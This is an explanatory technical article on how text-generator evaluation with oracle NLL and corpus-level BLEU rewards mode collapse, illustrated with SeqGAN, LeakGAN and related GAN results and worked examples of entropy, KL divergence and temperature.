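# Why quality-only scores for text generators reward mode collapse, and how to measure quality and diversity together

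## Comparing generators that write text without a prompt

An unconditional text generator writes text without a prompt or other input. Researchers train it on a collection of real text, such as sentences from news articles, and then draw new sentences from it. Because there is no prompt to answer, no single output can be the right one, so researchers have to compare the generator's whole output with real text. In the late 2010s, many of them graded each output separately and ranked generators by their average grade. A generator that repeats one well-graded sentence gets an excellent average. The same weakness reappeared in 2025 and 2026 in the evaluation of diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right.

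In mathematical terms the generator is a probability distribution over sequences of tokens, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. Most generators build this distribution one token at a time. Huszár (2015), in *How (Not) to Train Your Generative Model*, writes it as a product, in which each factor is the probability of a token given all the tokens before it:

Q(x₁, x₂, …, x_N) = Q(x₁) × Q(x₂ | x₁) × … × Q(x_N | x₁, …, x_N₋₁)

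Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *N-gram Language Models*, give an example of a simple model that predicts each word from only the word before it. They estimate its probabilities from 9,332 queries to a restaurant information system. A query starts with "i" with probability 0.25, "want" follows "i" with probability 0.33, "english" follows "want" with probability 0.0011, "food" follows "english" with probability 0.5, and the query ends after "food" with probability 0.68. Multiplying these gives 0.000031, the probability of the whole query "i want english food". To generate text using the same probabilities, the program draws a first word at random, draws each later word based on the one before it, and stops when it draws an end marker.

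A translation program has the same structure, except that every probability also depends on the input, which largely determines the content of a good output. *Large Language Models* (2026), a later chapter of the same textbook, describes translation as very constrained for this reason. Other tasks with an input allow more variety. In *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) trained one network to turn sentences into grammatical trees and another to caption photographs. Most sentences have one correct tree, while a photograph has many acceptable captions. The networks' perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options left at each token, was 1.1 for the trees and 7 for the captions. Text generated without any input can vary even more, because the topic isn't fixed either.

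A translation program that printed the same sentence for a thousand different source sentences would score badly on nearly all of them. Grading outputs one by one therefore works reasonably well for translation, and Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018), in *Language GANs Falling Short*, accept quality-only scores for tasks of that kind. An unconditional generator has no inputs to make its outputs vary.

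### Entropy, cross-entropy and KL divergence

A few definitions recur in everything that follows. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, so "the water of" is a 3-gram.

The negative log-likelihood of a text is minus the logarithm of its probability, so a text that is certain to appear has a value of 0 and less probable texts have higher values. For the restaurant query above, it is 10.4 using natural logarithms.

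Entropy is the average negative log-likelihood that a distribution assigns to its own samples, H(P) = −Σ P(x) log P(x). It is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2 and in nats when the logarithm is natural (Pecina and Helcl, 2025, *Statistical language modeling*). A generator that produces two sentences equally often has an entropy of 1 bit, or 0.69 nats, while one that always produces the same sentence has an entropy of 0.

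Cross-entropy, −Σ P(x) log Q(x), is the same average when the samples come from one distribution, P, and the probabilities from another, Q. If real text, P, consists of two equally common sentences and a generator, Q, gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the cross-entropy is 1.20 nats.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the part of the cross-entropy that comes from the mismatch between the two distributions. It equals cross-entropy minus entropy, or KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x)/Q(x)]. In the example, this is 1.20 − 0.69 = 0.51 nats. Swapping the distributions gives a different number, KL(Q‖P) = 0.37 nats. Both divergences are zero when the generator matches real text exactly.

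The direction matters a lot when a generator is imperfect. In an invented corpus, 49% of texts are sports reports, 49% are weather reports and 2% are garbled. One generator writes almost only sports reports. Another covers both subjects evenly but garbles 40% of its texts.

| | Sport | Weather | Garbled | KL(P‖Q), nats | KL(Q‖P), nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real text (P) | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
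| Narrow generator | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.57 | 0.62 |
| Loose generator | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.90 |

KL(P‖Q) averages over real text. Half of real text is about weather, but the narrow generator gives weather a probability of only 0.01, and that gap accounts for its high figure. KL(Q‖P) averages over the generator's own output. The narrow generator rarely produces weather text, so the shortage barely affects its figure, but the loose generator constantly produces garbled text, which raises its figure. KL(P‖Q) therefore penalises missing kinds of text, while KL(Q‖P) penalises implausible text. Huszár describes the same contrast for a model too simple to fit its data. Minimising KL(P‖Q) spreads the model over all the data, including the gaps between clusters, whereas minimising KL(Q‖P) typically concentrates it on the largest cluster.

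### Maximum likelihood, temperature and mode collapse

The standard way to train a text generator is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the training text as probable as possible. If the word "Chinese" occurs 400 times in a million words, the maximum-likelihood estimate of its probability is 0.0004, the value that makes that count most likely. A neural network's parameters can't be calculated directly from counts in this way, so a training program adjusts them step by step to lower the negative log-likelihood of each real token given the real tokens before it.

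Maximum-likelihood training minimises the cross-entropy between real text and the model. Because training cannot change the entropy of real text, this is equivalent to minimising KL(P‖Q), where P is the distribution of real text and Q is the model's. A maximum-likelihood model should therefore rarely leave out a kind of text entirely. Its typical fault is assigning some probability to sentences that nobody would write.

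Temperature changes how a trained model samples. Before each token, the network computes a score for every word in its vocabulary, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. *Large Language Models* gives an example with four candidate words after "So long and thanks for". The scores are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that", which give probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. To apply a temperature, the program divides every score by it before the softmax. The probabilities become 0.59, 0.32, 0.07 and 0.02 at a temperature of 0.5, and 0.35, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15 at a temperature of 2. As the temperature approaches 0, the top word's probability approaches 1, and the choice stops being random.

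Caccia and colleagues show the effect on whole sentences from a maximum-likelihood model of news text. These are the openings of the two samples they print at each setting:

| Temperature | First sample | Second sample |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | "If you go at watch crucial characters putting awareness in Washington" | "Front wants zero house blood number places than above spin 5" |
| 1.0 | "Researchers are expected to comment on where a scheme is sold" | "We know you're going to build the kind of home" |
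| 0.7 | "The other witnesses are believed to have been injured" | "The company's net income fell to 5.29 billion" |
| 0 | "The company's shares rose 1.5 percent to 1.81 percent" | "The company's shares rose 1.5 percent to 1.81 percent" |

At a temperature of 2.0, the grammar breaks down. At 1.0, the sentences are mostly grammatical but wander, and at 0.7 they could nearly pass for news agency copy. At 0, the model prints the same sentence twice, and that sentence contains a small error, since share prices do not rise to a percentage. Two samples per setting are only an illustration, but at 0 the model would repeat the sentence however many samples the researchers drew, because there is no randomness or input to make one output differ from another.

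That last row is an extreme case of mode collapse, a generator's loss of variety. A mode is a peak in a distribution, here a kind of text that is common in the training data, and a collapsed generator produces only a few of them. A low sampling temperature causes collapse that a user can undo by raising the temperature. Training can also cause collapse, which is then built into the model's parameters.

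### Exposure bias and the first text GANs

In 2015, maximum-likelihood models often generated poor text, which Bengio and colleagues attributed to a mismatch between training and generation. During training, the model predicts each token from a prefix of real text, but during generation it uses a prefix it has produced itself. One odd token can lead to a prefix unlike any in the training data, which makes the model's predictions worse and further odd tokens more likely. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) called this mismatch exposure bias in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*.

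Bengio and colleagues' remedy, scheduled sampling, replaced more and more of the real prefix with the model's own tokens as training went on. On image captions it raised BLEU-4, a score for n-gram overlap with captions written by people, from 28.8 to 30.6. But the training target was still the next word of the real sentence, whatever the model had generated so far. In an example from Ranzato and colleagues, the real sentence is "I took a long walk", and a model that has already produced "I took a walk" is trained to produce "walk" again. Huszár showed that the method can miss the true distribution even with unlimited data. When the prefix consists entirely of the model's own tokens, the best solution ignores the preceding words and learns only which words tend to appear at each position.

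Generative adversarial networks (GANs), which had already worked well on images, looked like a better solution. A GAN trains two networks against each other. The discriminator estimates the probability that an example is real, and the generator adjusts its parameters to raise that estimate for its own output. Because the generator trains on its own text, training and generation no longer differ. In *SeqGAN*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016) gave exposure bias as a main reason for applying GANs to text.

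An image generator can use the discriminator's feedback to make a pixel slightly darker, but a text generator usually cannot make such a small change to a word. Yu and colleagues got around this with reinforcement learning, which strengthens choices that lead to high rewards. For each token, their generator completes the sentence several times, and the discriminator's average score for the completed sentences becomes that token's reward. They started from a maximum-likelihood model, switched to adversarial training, and reported an improvement on synthetic sequences whose true probabilities they could compute. Several other text GANs followed.

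Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), a group that included several of SeqGAN's creators, attribute SeqGAN's mode collapse to its reward-based learning rule in their survey *Neural Text Generation*. The rule keeps raising the probability of tokens that the discriminator rates highly, so the generator ends up imitating a limited part of the real distribution. One symptom was that SeqGAN tended to write short sentences, which are easier to get right.

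It is doubtful that exposure bias was ever the main problem. He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, tested it on a maximum-likelihood model of Wikipedia text. They had the model continue both real prefixes and prefixes it had generated, then divided the score of the continuations from real prefixes by the score of those from generated ones. If errors accumulate, this ratio should exceed 1 and grow as the prefix gets longer. With BLEU as the score, it stayed between 0.998 and 1.003 for prefixes of 20 to 60 words. When they compared real prefixes with shuffled ones, the ratio rose from 1.06 to 1.10 over the same lengths, so the test could detect harm from bad prefixes. They concluded that exposure bias does limited harm, which does not seem to accumulate.

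Recent theory points to another source of error. Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, cite a proof that next-token training need not amplify errors when the model family contains the true distribution. When it does not, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning*, show that maximum likelihood can multiply the smallest achievable error by a factor proportional to the length of the text, even without exposure bias. In their example, a single parameter controls predictions in both a common context and a rare one. A poor fit in the rare context adds to the log-likelihood penalty at every token, so over a long text maximum likelihood fits the rare context at the expense of the common one. Jiang and colleagues still describe the practical importance of exposure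 bias as debated.

### Quality and diversity as separate questions

Researchers built text GANs to generate more plausible sentences, and some of these models did, but from a narrower range. Comparing such a model with a maximum-likelihood one therefore requires measuring both quality, meaning how good each text is, and diversity, meaning how well the texts together cover the range of real text.

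Neither answer can be worked out from the other. In the invented example above, 98% of the narrow generator's texts are readable, compared with 60% of the loose generator's. A judge who read the outputs one at a time would prefer the narrow generator, and would be right about every text. But the judge couldn't tell from any single sports report that weather reports were missing. Detecting that requires looking at many outputs together and comparing them with a collection of real text.

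Measuring both quality and diversity can leave a comparison without a winner, since a generator with a narrow range of outputs scores higher on quality and one with a wider range scores higher on diversity. Temperature also affects the comparison, because the same trained model produces tidier and more repetitive text at 0.7 than at 1.0. A difference between two published models may therefore reflect little more than their sampling settings, so Caccia and colleagues compared models across a range of temperatures.

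## The oracle-likelihood test on synthetic sequences

Nobody knows the true probability of a sentence in a real language, so researchers cannot compute exactly how plausible a generator's output is. Yu and colleagues therefore invented an artificial language with known probabilities to test SeqGAN. Other researchers later reused the test and ranked their text GANs by its score.

### How the test works

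The artificial language comes from an oracle, a fixed model that stands in for the source of real text. Yu and colleagues used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that processes a sequence one token at a time and stores information about earlier tokens. They drew its weights at random from a standard normal distribution and never trained it. Its tokens are numbers and its sequences have no meaning, but the probability of each token depends on the tokens before it, and a generator can learn those dependencies.

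The test then runs as follows:

1. The oracle generates 10,000 sequences of 20 tokens each, which serve as the training set.
2. The researchers train each generator on these sequences.
3. Each trained generator produces 100,000 new sequences.
4. The oracle computes the probability of every new sequence, and the researchers average the negative log-likelihoods.

The result is the oracle NLL, and lower counts as better:

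NLL_oracle = −E_{Y∼G} [ Σₜ log O(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ]

Y is a sequence from the generator G, O is the oracle's probability for the next token, the sum is over the tokens in the sequence, and E is the average over all the generator's sequences. Suppose a generator produces three tokens, and the oracle gives them probabilities of 0.01, 0.002 and 0.005. The sequence's negative log-likelihood is 4.61 + 6.21 + 5.30 = 16.12, or 5.37 per token.

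The formula adds up the tokens, but the published scores are averages per token. The oracle code that Yu and colleagues released, *target_lstm.py*, computes both a per-token average and a total for each sequence. Random tokens scored 10.310 in the SeqGAN paper, which is too low to be a total for 20 tokens. A program that picks every word with equal probability cannot average less than ln V per token, where V is the vocabulary size, however the oracle distributes its probabilities. Even with a vocabulary of two words, the minimum total for 20 tokens is 13.9. The SeqGAN paper doesn't give a vocabulary size, but Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018), a group that included three of SeqGAN's creators, used 5,000 words in their version of the test in *Texygen*. With 5,000 words, the minimum for random tokens is 8.52 per token, or 170 for a sequence of 20.

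Small differences per token add up over a sequence. If one generator scores 0.3 lower than another, the geometric mean probability of its sequences under the oracle is about 400 times higher.

### Why a low score was supposed to mean realistic text

The usual alternative, held-out NLL, averages over real text, so a generator can do well on it and still produce a lot of garbled output, as the loose generator did in the invented example of sports and weather reports. Measuring how well the samples read requires a score that averages over the samples.

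Yu and colleagues considered human readers the most accurate judges of samples, and they assumed that a reader has learned an accurate model of natural text. To pass a Turing test, in which people try to tell machine output from human output, a generator should then produce text that is probable under the reader's model. The synthetic test replaces the reader with the oracle, which gives exact probabilities and can score 100,000 sequences, far more than a panel of readers could. Yu and colleagues called oracle NLL "a perfect evaluation metric" for this setting.

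They took the link to the Turing test from Huszár, who did propose it, with the same assumption about the reader. But Huszár went on to warn that a model could achieve the best value by always producing the single most likely output. To prevent that, Huszár added a second term that rewards entropy, which turns the score into a KL divergence:

KL(Q‖P) = −E_{x∼Q} log P(x) + E_{x∼Q} log Q(x)

Here Q is the generator and P is the source of real text. The first term is the oracle NLL, and the second is minus the generator's entropy. Huszár endorsed the whole expression as an idealised measure of how realistic samples look. SeqGAN's evaluation used only the first term.

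Huszár also considered the full divergence impractical as a training objective. A finite collection of real text gives zero probability to every sentence outside it, so the divergence is infinite for any generator that writes something new. That objection doesn't apply to the synthetic test, because the oracle gives every possible sequence some probability. The generators in the test can also compute the probabilities of their own sequences, so Yu and colleagues could have estimated the missing entropy term from the same 100,000 samples. For random tokens, assuming a vocabulary of 5,000, the entropy is 8.52 nats per token, so the divergence is 10.31 − 8.52 = 1.79 nats per token. A perfect copy of the oracle has a divergence of zero. A generator that repeats one sequence has zero entropy, so its divergence equals its full negative log-likelihood under the oracle.

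### What SeqGAN changed, and the first results

SeqGAN uses a form of reinforcement learning called policy gradient. After the generator produces a sequence, the training program adjusts the parameters to make each token more probable in its context, by an amount proportional to that token's reward:

change in parameters ∝ Σₜ Rₜ × ∇ log G(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

∇ is the direction to move the parameters to raise the token's log-probability. A token with a reward of 0.9 gets nine times as much weight in the update as a token with a reward of 0.1. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, tokens with low rewards lose probability. In SeqGAN, the reward Rₜ is the discriminator's average score for the completed sequences.

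Lu and colleagues point out that maximum likelihood fits the same scheme. The tokens come from real text instead of the generator, and every reward is 1. This makes it easier to see what separates the generators that Yu and colleagues compared:

| Generator | Preceding tokens during training | What the training encourages | Oracle NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | None | Nothing | 10.310 |
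| Maximum likelihood | Real | The real next token | 9.038 |
| Scheduled sampling | Real at first, then increasingly its own | The real next token | 8.985 |
| PG-BLEU | Its own | N-gram overlap with the training set | 8.946 |
| SeqGAN | Its own | The discriminator's estimate that the sequence is real | 8.736 |

The most informative comparison is between PG-BLEU and SeqGAN. Both start from a maximum-likelihood model and continue training with policy gradient, so they differ mainly in the reward. SeqGAN, whose reward comes from a discriminator that keeps learning, did better by 0.21 per token than PG-BLEU, which uses a fixed formula for n-gram overlap. Scheduled sampling, the earlier remedy for exposure bias, gained only 0.05 over maximum likelihood.

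SeqGAN was sensitive to its training schedule. When Yu and colleagues updated the generator many times for each discriminator update, the discriminator fell behind and gave misleading rewards. When they stopped the initial maximum-likelihood training after 20 epochs (passes through the training set), well before it converged, adversarial training improved the generator slowly and erratically. The generator's sequences were so poor that the discriminator could easily recognise them as fake, so it gave nearly every token the same low reward and the generator had little to learn from.

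The SeqGAN paper reported that SeqGAN's lead over every baseline was statistically significant, with p-values below 10⁻⁶. With 100,000 samples per generator, even a tiny difference would pass that test. The test accounts for randomness in sampling from a trained model, but not for how much the score would change if someone trained the model again or with other settings. That change can be larger than SeqGAN's 0.30 lead over the maximum-likelihood baseline. When Caccia and colleagues later trained their own maximum-likelihood model on the task, it scored 9.40 at a temperature of 1, which is 0.36 worse than that baseline.

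### How the score became a ranking

The SeqGAN code and oracle were public, so other groups could run the same test and list their scores beside the earlier ones. Lin, Li and colleagues (2017) did this in *Adversarial Ranking for Language Generation* with RankGAN, which scored 8.247. Their table repeats the SeqGAN paper's figures for maximum likelihood, PG-BLEU and SeqGAN exactly. They also presented Huszár's conditional argument as fact, stating that the lower the score, the more likely a sentence is to pass the Turing test.

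RankGAN based the reward on a ranking instead of an estimate of whether a sequence is real. A ranking network compares each generated sequence with several real ones by how closely each resembles a real reference sequence. The generator receives a larger reward when its sequence ranks higher, so it can still learn when all its output is easy to recognise as fake.

LeakGAN brought a much larger drop, to 7.038. *Long Text Generation via Adversarial Training with Leaked Information* (Guo, Lu and colleagues, 2017) introduced it to guide the generator before a sequence is complete. At every token, the discriminator passes its internal description of the unfinished sequence to the generator. One part of the generator, the Manager, turns this description into a goal, and another, the Worker, uses the goal to pick the next token.

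Several other things changed at the same time, so the drop is weak evidence about the effect of adversarial training itself. LeakGAN was already ahead of the other models after its initial training, before the adversarial stage began, and Guo and colleagues credit the new architecture for this. They also alternated adversarial training with more maximum-likelihood training to limit mode collapse. They used a lower temperature for sampling than for training, so some of the improvement may have come from the sampling settings alone.

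Shi, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Toward Diverse Text Generation with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reached 6.913. Their method, listed as IRL in the table below, learns a reward for each token, so the generator gets feedback before the sequence is complete. It also adds the generator's entropy to the training objective to encourage variety. Huszár had included this entropy term, but the oracle test left it out. So Shi and colleagues trained their model to be diverse, but on the synthetic task they compared it with other models using a score that doesn't reward diversity.

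Guo and colleagues had also introduced a version of the test with sequences of 40 tokens, and Shi and colleagues used both lengths:

| Model | Oracle NLL, 20 tokens | Oracle NLL, 40 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 9.038 | 10.411 |
| SeqGAN | 8.736 | 10.310 |
| RankGAN | 8.247 | 9.958 |
| LeakGAN | 7.038 | 7.191 |
| IRL | 6.913 | 7.083 |
| The oracle's own sequences | 5.750 | 4.071 |

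The last row estimates the oracle's entropy, which is also the score that a perfect copy of the oracle would get. At 20 tokens, 5.750 corresponds to a choice among about 314 equally likely words at each step. Guo and colleagues described this row as an upper bound on performance, but a generator can get a lower, and therefore better, score by sticking to sequences to which the oracle assigns unusually high probability. Caccia and colleagues later got such a score from an ordinary maximum-likelihood model by lowering its sampling temperature.

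Since a score can pass the target, a fall towards it is also ambiguous. Oracle NLL alone cannot show whether LeakGAN scored 7.038 because it learned the oracle's dependencies better than RankGAN did, because it produced a narrower selection of sequences, or both.

### What the oracle can and cannot measure

One strength of the test is that the oracle's probabilities are exact, whereas a score on real text depends on which reference texts or judges the researchers choose. Anyone with the code can repeat the evaluation without paying readers. With so many samples, chance hardly affects the average. If a generator produces sequences that are nearly impossible under the oracle, its score will be worse.

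Success on the task may not carry over to language, because a random LSTM has dependencies between tokens but no grammar, topics or meaning. Zhu and colleagues left BLEU out of their synthetic experiment because the oracle's words have no meaning. A generator could be good at imitating the oracle's arbitrary patterns but poor at keeping a news story consistent, or the other way round.

The training set is also small, at 200,000 tokens. With a vocabulary of 5,000, each word appears 40 times on average, and the generator has to learn how each word's probability depends on everything before it. The maximum-likelihood generator is an LSTM like the oracle, so with unlimited data it could in principle recover the oracle exactly. Its score of 9.038, far above 5.750, probably reflects the shortage of data at least as much as any flaw in maximum likelihood, so the task mainly compares ways of learning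 from few examples.

The more serious omission is diversity, since the oracle grades each sequence separately. A generator that produces 100,000 copies of one sequence gets the same score as one that produces 100,000 different sequences whose average grade equals that sequence's grade. Caccia and colleagues called the test "entirely blind to diversity".

The synthetic setting allows a better comparison, because the oracle can supply fresh sequences on which to compute the generator's NLL. Zhu and colleagues added this held-out NLL to their benchmark in 2018. During the initial training stage, TextGAN had the best oracle NLL of all the models they tested but the worst held-out NLL, meaning it covered the oracle's data least well. *Adversarial Sub-sequence for Text Generation* (2019) still used oracle NLL to measure quality, but also reported held-out NLL to measure diversity. For real text,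 which has no oracle, it measured quality with BLEU.

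## Corpus-level BLEU on real text

The oracle test works only for an invented language. To compare generators on real text, Yu and colleagues used BLEU (bilingual evaluation understudy), a score Kishore Papineni and three colleagues introduced in 2002 to grade machine translation. BLEU measures how much a program's output overlaps with human translations of the same sentence. Yu and colleagues kept the formula but compared each output with an entire test set, so a generator can repeat itself without losing points.

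### How BLEU grades a translation

BLEU is based on n-gram precision, the share of the output's n-grams that also appear in a reference translation. Repeating a common word can easily inflate plain precision. The documentation of NLTK, a Python library for processing language, gives the example of an output that is "the" repeated seven times, with the references "the cat is on the mat" and "there is a cat on the mat". All seven words appear in a reference, so the plain precision is 7/7. BLEU clips the count, so it counts an n-gram at most as many times as it appears in the reference that contains it most often. "The" appears at most twice in a reference, so the clipped precision is 2/7, or 0.29.

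Very short outputs can also inflate precision. The output "of the" has perfect precision whenever a reference contains that phrase. BLEU therefore multiplies its score by a brevity penalty, which depends on the output's length, c, and the length of the reference closest to it in length, r. The penalty is 1 when c is at least r, and e^(1 − r/c) when c is smaller. For a 12-word output and a 28-word reference, the penalty is 0.26.

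The full formula multiplies the penalty by the geometric mean of the clipped precisions:

BLEU-N = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

BP is the brevity penalty, p₁ is the precision for single words, p₂ the precision for pairs of words, and so on up to runs of N words. Longer n-grams are harder to match, so the score normally falls as N rises. One 18-word translation in the NLTK documentation scores 0.75 on BLEU-2, 0.62 on BLEU-3, 0.50 on BLEU-4 and 0.39 on BLEU-5. Because the formula multiplies the precisions, a sentence with no matching 4-gram gets a BLEU-4 of zero, however well its individual words match. Many programs replace the zero with a small value, which is called smoothing.

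### A whole test set as the reference

A translation usually has a few references, which all translate the same source sentence. An unconditional generator has no source sentence, so there is no obvious choice of real sentences to compare its output with. Earlier work on Chinese poetry had looked for references for each line based on the line before it. Yu and colleagues used the whole test set as references for every generated sentence, reasoning that a generator learns patterns from examples of good text and then produces something new. *Distributional Discrepancy* (2020) notes that unconditional generation usually has hundreds of thousands of real sentences as references, although several of the experiments described below used 10,000 or 20,000.

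This version of the score became known as corpus-level BLEU. Nguyen (2021), in *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation*, writes it as an average over the generated sentences:

Corpus-BLEU(S, R) = (1/|S|) × Σ BLEU(s, R)

S is the set of generated sentences, |S| is the number of sentences in S, R is the whole reference set, and the sum runs over every sentence s in S.

Translation researchers use "corpus-level BLEU" for a different calculation, in which they sum the matching n-grams and the total n-grams across all outputs before dividing. In an NLTK example with two translations, 4 of the 15 4-grams match in one and 4 of the 8 in the other. Pooling the counts gives a precision of 8/23, or 0.35, while averaging the two precisions gives 0.38. The full BLEU scores are 0.592 with pooling and 0.622 with averaging. Each translation is also compared with its own references, while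 a text generator's sentences all share the same ones.

Such a large set of references weakens both of BLEU's safeguards. Almost any output will have a reference about as short, so the brevity penalty rarely applies. That matters for models such as SeqGAN, which tended to write short sentences. *Latent Code and Text-based Generative Adversarial Networks for Soft-text Generation* (2019) omitted the penalty when scoring sentences against a full test set. Clipping also becomes more lenient, because a single reference with five occurrences of "the" raises the limit for that word to five in every output. A sentence's n-grams can also match many unrelated references, such as a football report for its opening and a court case for its ending.

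The score also depends on the number of references, since adding references can only add matching n-grams. *Jointly Measuring Diversity and Quality in Text Generation Models* (Montahaei, Alihosseini and Soleymani Baghshah, 2019) reports a BLEU-5 of 0.454 for real image captions from the COCO collection, scored against 20,000 others. Caccia and colleagues got 0.22 for real captions from the same collection. Differences in test set size, caption selection and software could all have contributed to the gap. Comparing BLEU scores from different papers is therefore not very informative unless the setup is identical.

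### Where diversity drops out

Clipping limits repetition only within a sentence. The counts restart with each sentence, so a sentence that matches a reference once matches it equally well every time it is repeated.

Montahaei and colleagues argue that when the whole test set is the reference, BLEU shows whether the generated sentences are valid but not what proportion of the real sentences the generator can cover. BLEU doesn't measure coverage in translation either, but this does little harm there because the source sentences are varied.

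In a small invented example of the effect, the test set has three sentences: "the cat sat on the mat", "a dog ran in the park" and "the bird sang in a tree". Generator A outputs the first sentence three times, while Generator B outputs three different sentences.

| Generator | Output | Matching words | Matching pairs | BLEU-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | the cat sat on the mat (three times) | 6 of 6 | 5 of 5 | 1.000 |
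| B | the cat sat in the park | 6 of 6 | 4 of 5 | 0.894 |
| B | a dog ran in a tree | 5 of 6 | 5 of 5 | 0.913 |
| B | the bird sang on the mat | 6 of 6 | 4 of 5 | 0.894 |

Generator A averages 1.000 and generator B averages 0.90. B scores lower because no reference contains the pair "sat in" or "sang on", and because no single reference contains "a" twice. BLEU does not penalize A for leaving out the dog and the bird.

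Pooling the counts, as translation researchers do, would not change A's score, because the program would still clip each sentence's counts before adding them up. Clipping all the output at once does change the result. Suppose the program merges each generator's three sentences and credits each n-gram only as often as it appears in the three references together. Only 8 of A's 18 words and 5 of its 15 pairs then count, for a BLEU-2 of 0.38. All 18 of B's words and 13 of its 15 pairs count, for a score of 0.93. B now ranks above A because A's repeated sentences use the same few n-grams more often than the references do.

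Generator A also copied its sentence word for word from the data. BLEU does not distinguish copying a sentence from composing one. In a real experiment the generator does not train on the test set, but it can still memorise phrases from its training set. Results from Zhu and colleagues suggest that this happens a lot. They took 20,000 COCO captions, used half for training and half for testing, and scored each generator against both halves. New captions should score about the same against either half. Instead, BLEU-5 was much higher against the training captions than against the test captions, which the test score alone would not show: 0.392 versus 0.189 for the maximum-likelihood model, and 0.348 versus 0.180 for SeqGAN.

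Trained generators have also scored well while covering little of the data. When Montahaei and colleagues tested models on COCO captions, RankGAN beat the maximum-likelihood model on BLEU-5, by 0.376 to 0.334. But its held-out NLL was much worse, at 48.8 against 38.4, which suggests that it gave very low probability to some kinds of real captions. Montahaei and colleagues caution that held-out NLL favours maximum likelihood, which trains on that quantity, so the gap probably overstates RankGAN's disadvantage.

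Lu and colleagues found a more extreme case when they trained several generators on news sentences. TextGAN and the maximum-likelihood model tied on BLEU-5, at 0.133. But TextGAN's sentences were nearly identical to one another, with a Self-BLEU (a measure of overlap among a generator's own sentences) of 0.962, compared with 0.171 for the maximum-likelihood model. TextGAN did much worse on BLEU-2, at 0.205 against 0.771, so a collapsed generator does not always score well on BLEU, because its score depends on how well its repeated phrases match the references.

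Lu and colleagues also tried PG-BLEU, the method from the oracle test that uses BLEU as the training reward. On real text, its outputs all followed a single pattern, so Lu and colleagues left it out of their results. They attributed this pattern to training that had settled on a local optimum, a solution that small changes cannot improve. But better training would not necessarily have made the outputs more varied, because BLEU does not measure variety.

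### SeqGAN's results on poems, speeches and music

Yu and colleagues applied the score to 16,394 Chinese quatrains of twenty characters each, 11,092 paragraphs from Barack Obama's political speeches, and 695 folk tunes, which they turned into sequences of piano notes. They used BLEU-2 for the poems because most words in classical Chinese poetry are one or two characters long.

| Data | Measure | Maximum likelihood | SeqGAN | Real data |
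|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese poems | BLEU-2 | 0.6670 | 0.7389 | 0.746 |
| Obama speeches | BLEU-3 | 0.519 | 0.556 | not given |
| Obama speeches | BLEU-4 | 0.416 | 0.427 | not given |
| Folk tunes | BLEU-4 | 0.9210 | 0.9406 | not given |

SeqGAN led on every measure. On the poems, it closed about nine-tenths of the gap between maximum likelihood and real poetry. Expert readers also preferred its poems to the baseline's. Yu and colleagues concluded that SeqGAN had a significant advantage and that its poems performed comparably to real ones.

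The BLEU figures support only the narrower conclusion that SeqGAN's outputs contained more character and word sequences from the test set. As with oracle NLL, the lead could reflect better writing or just a narrower range of outputs, and the published comparison included no measure of diversity to show which.

SeqGAN's lead over maximum likelihood also did not hold consistently when Lu and colleagues compared the two on other data. On news sentences, SeqGAN scored lower at every n-gram length, with a BLEU-5 of 0.086 against 0.133. On COCO captions the two were close, with SeqGAN slightly ahead on BLEU-2 (0.745 against 0.731) and slightly behind on BLEU-5 (0.180 against 0.189).

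Results on Chinese poetry have varied even more. Budhkar, Vishnubhotla and colleagues (2019), in *Generative Adversarial Networks for text using word2vec intermediaries*, trained their own GAN on five-character lines from the same collection and got a BLEU-2 of at most 0.26 on the test set. They could not reproduce the 0.88 that Rajeswar and colleagues had reported for an earlier GAN. They also found little overlap between the character pairs in the training and test sets, which makes a score of 0.88 hard to explain.

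### A weak measure of quality

Even a researcher who cared only about quality would have reason to distrust BLEU. Caccia and colleagues scored real news sentences from the training data against the test set and listed the result beside the generators' scores. The table below combines some of their figures with the maximum-likelihood result from Lu and colleagues, in the fourth row:

| Source of the sentences | BLEU-2 | BLEU-3 | BLEU-4 | BLEU-5 |
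|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real news | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| SeqGAN | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| LeakGAN | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Maximum likelihood, temperature 0.8 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.32 |

LeakGAN scored higher than real news on every measure except BLEU-2, and a maximum-likelihood model at a temperature of 0.8 scored higher than real news on all four. Neither model writes better than a journalist. They probably scored higher because real news is full of names, figures and unusual phrases that appear in no other sentence, while a generator at a low temperature keeps to common phrases that the references are bound to contain. A generator can therefore get a better BLEU score than real text, just as it could get a better oracle NLL than the oracle's own sequences.

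Caccia and colleagues then adjusted the temperature of a maximum-likelihood model until its BLEU scores were as close as possible to those of real news, which happened at a temperature of about 0.95. Three random samples at that setting were sometimes grammatical but made little sense, which would be surprising if BLEU tracked quality. One described asking the Scottish government "to make the changes as secret free environment based on competition". To get good samples consistently, they had to lower the temperature until BLEU-5 was about 0.46, twice that of real text. They judged the samples themselves rather than running a controlled study with independent judges, but the mismatch between BLEU and readability is large.

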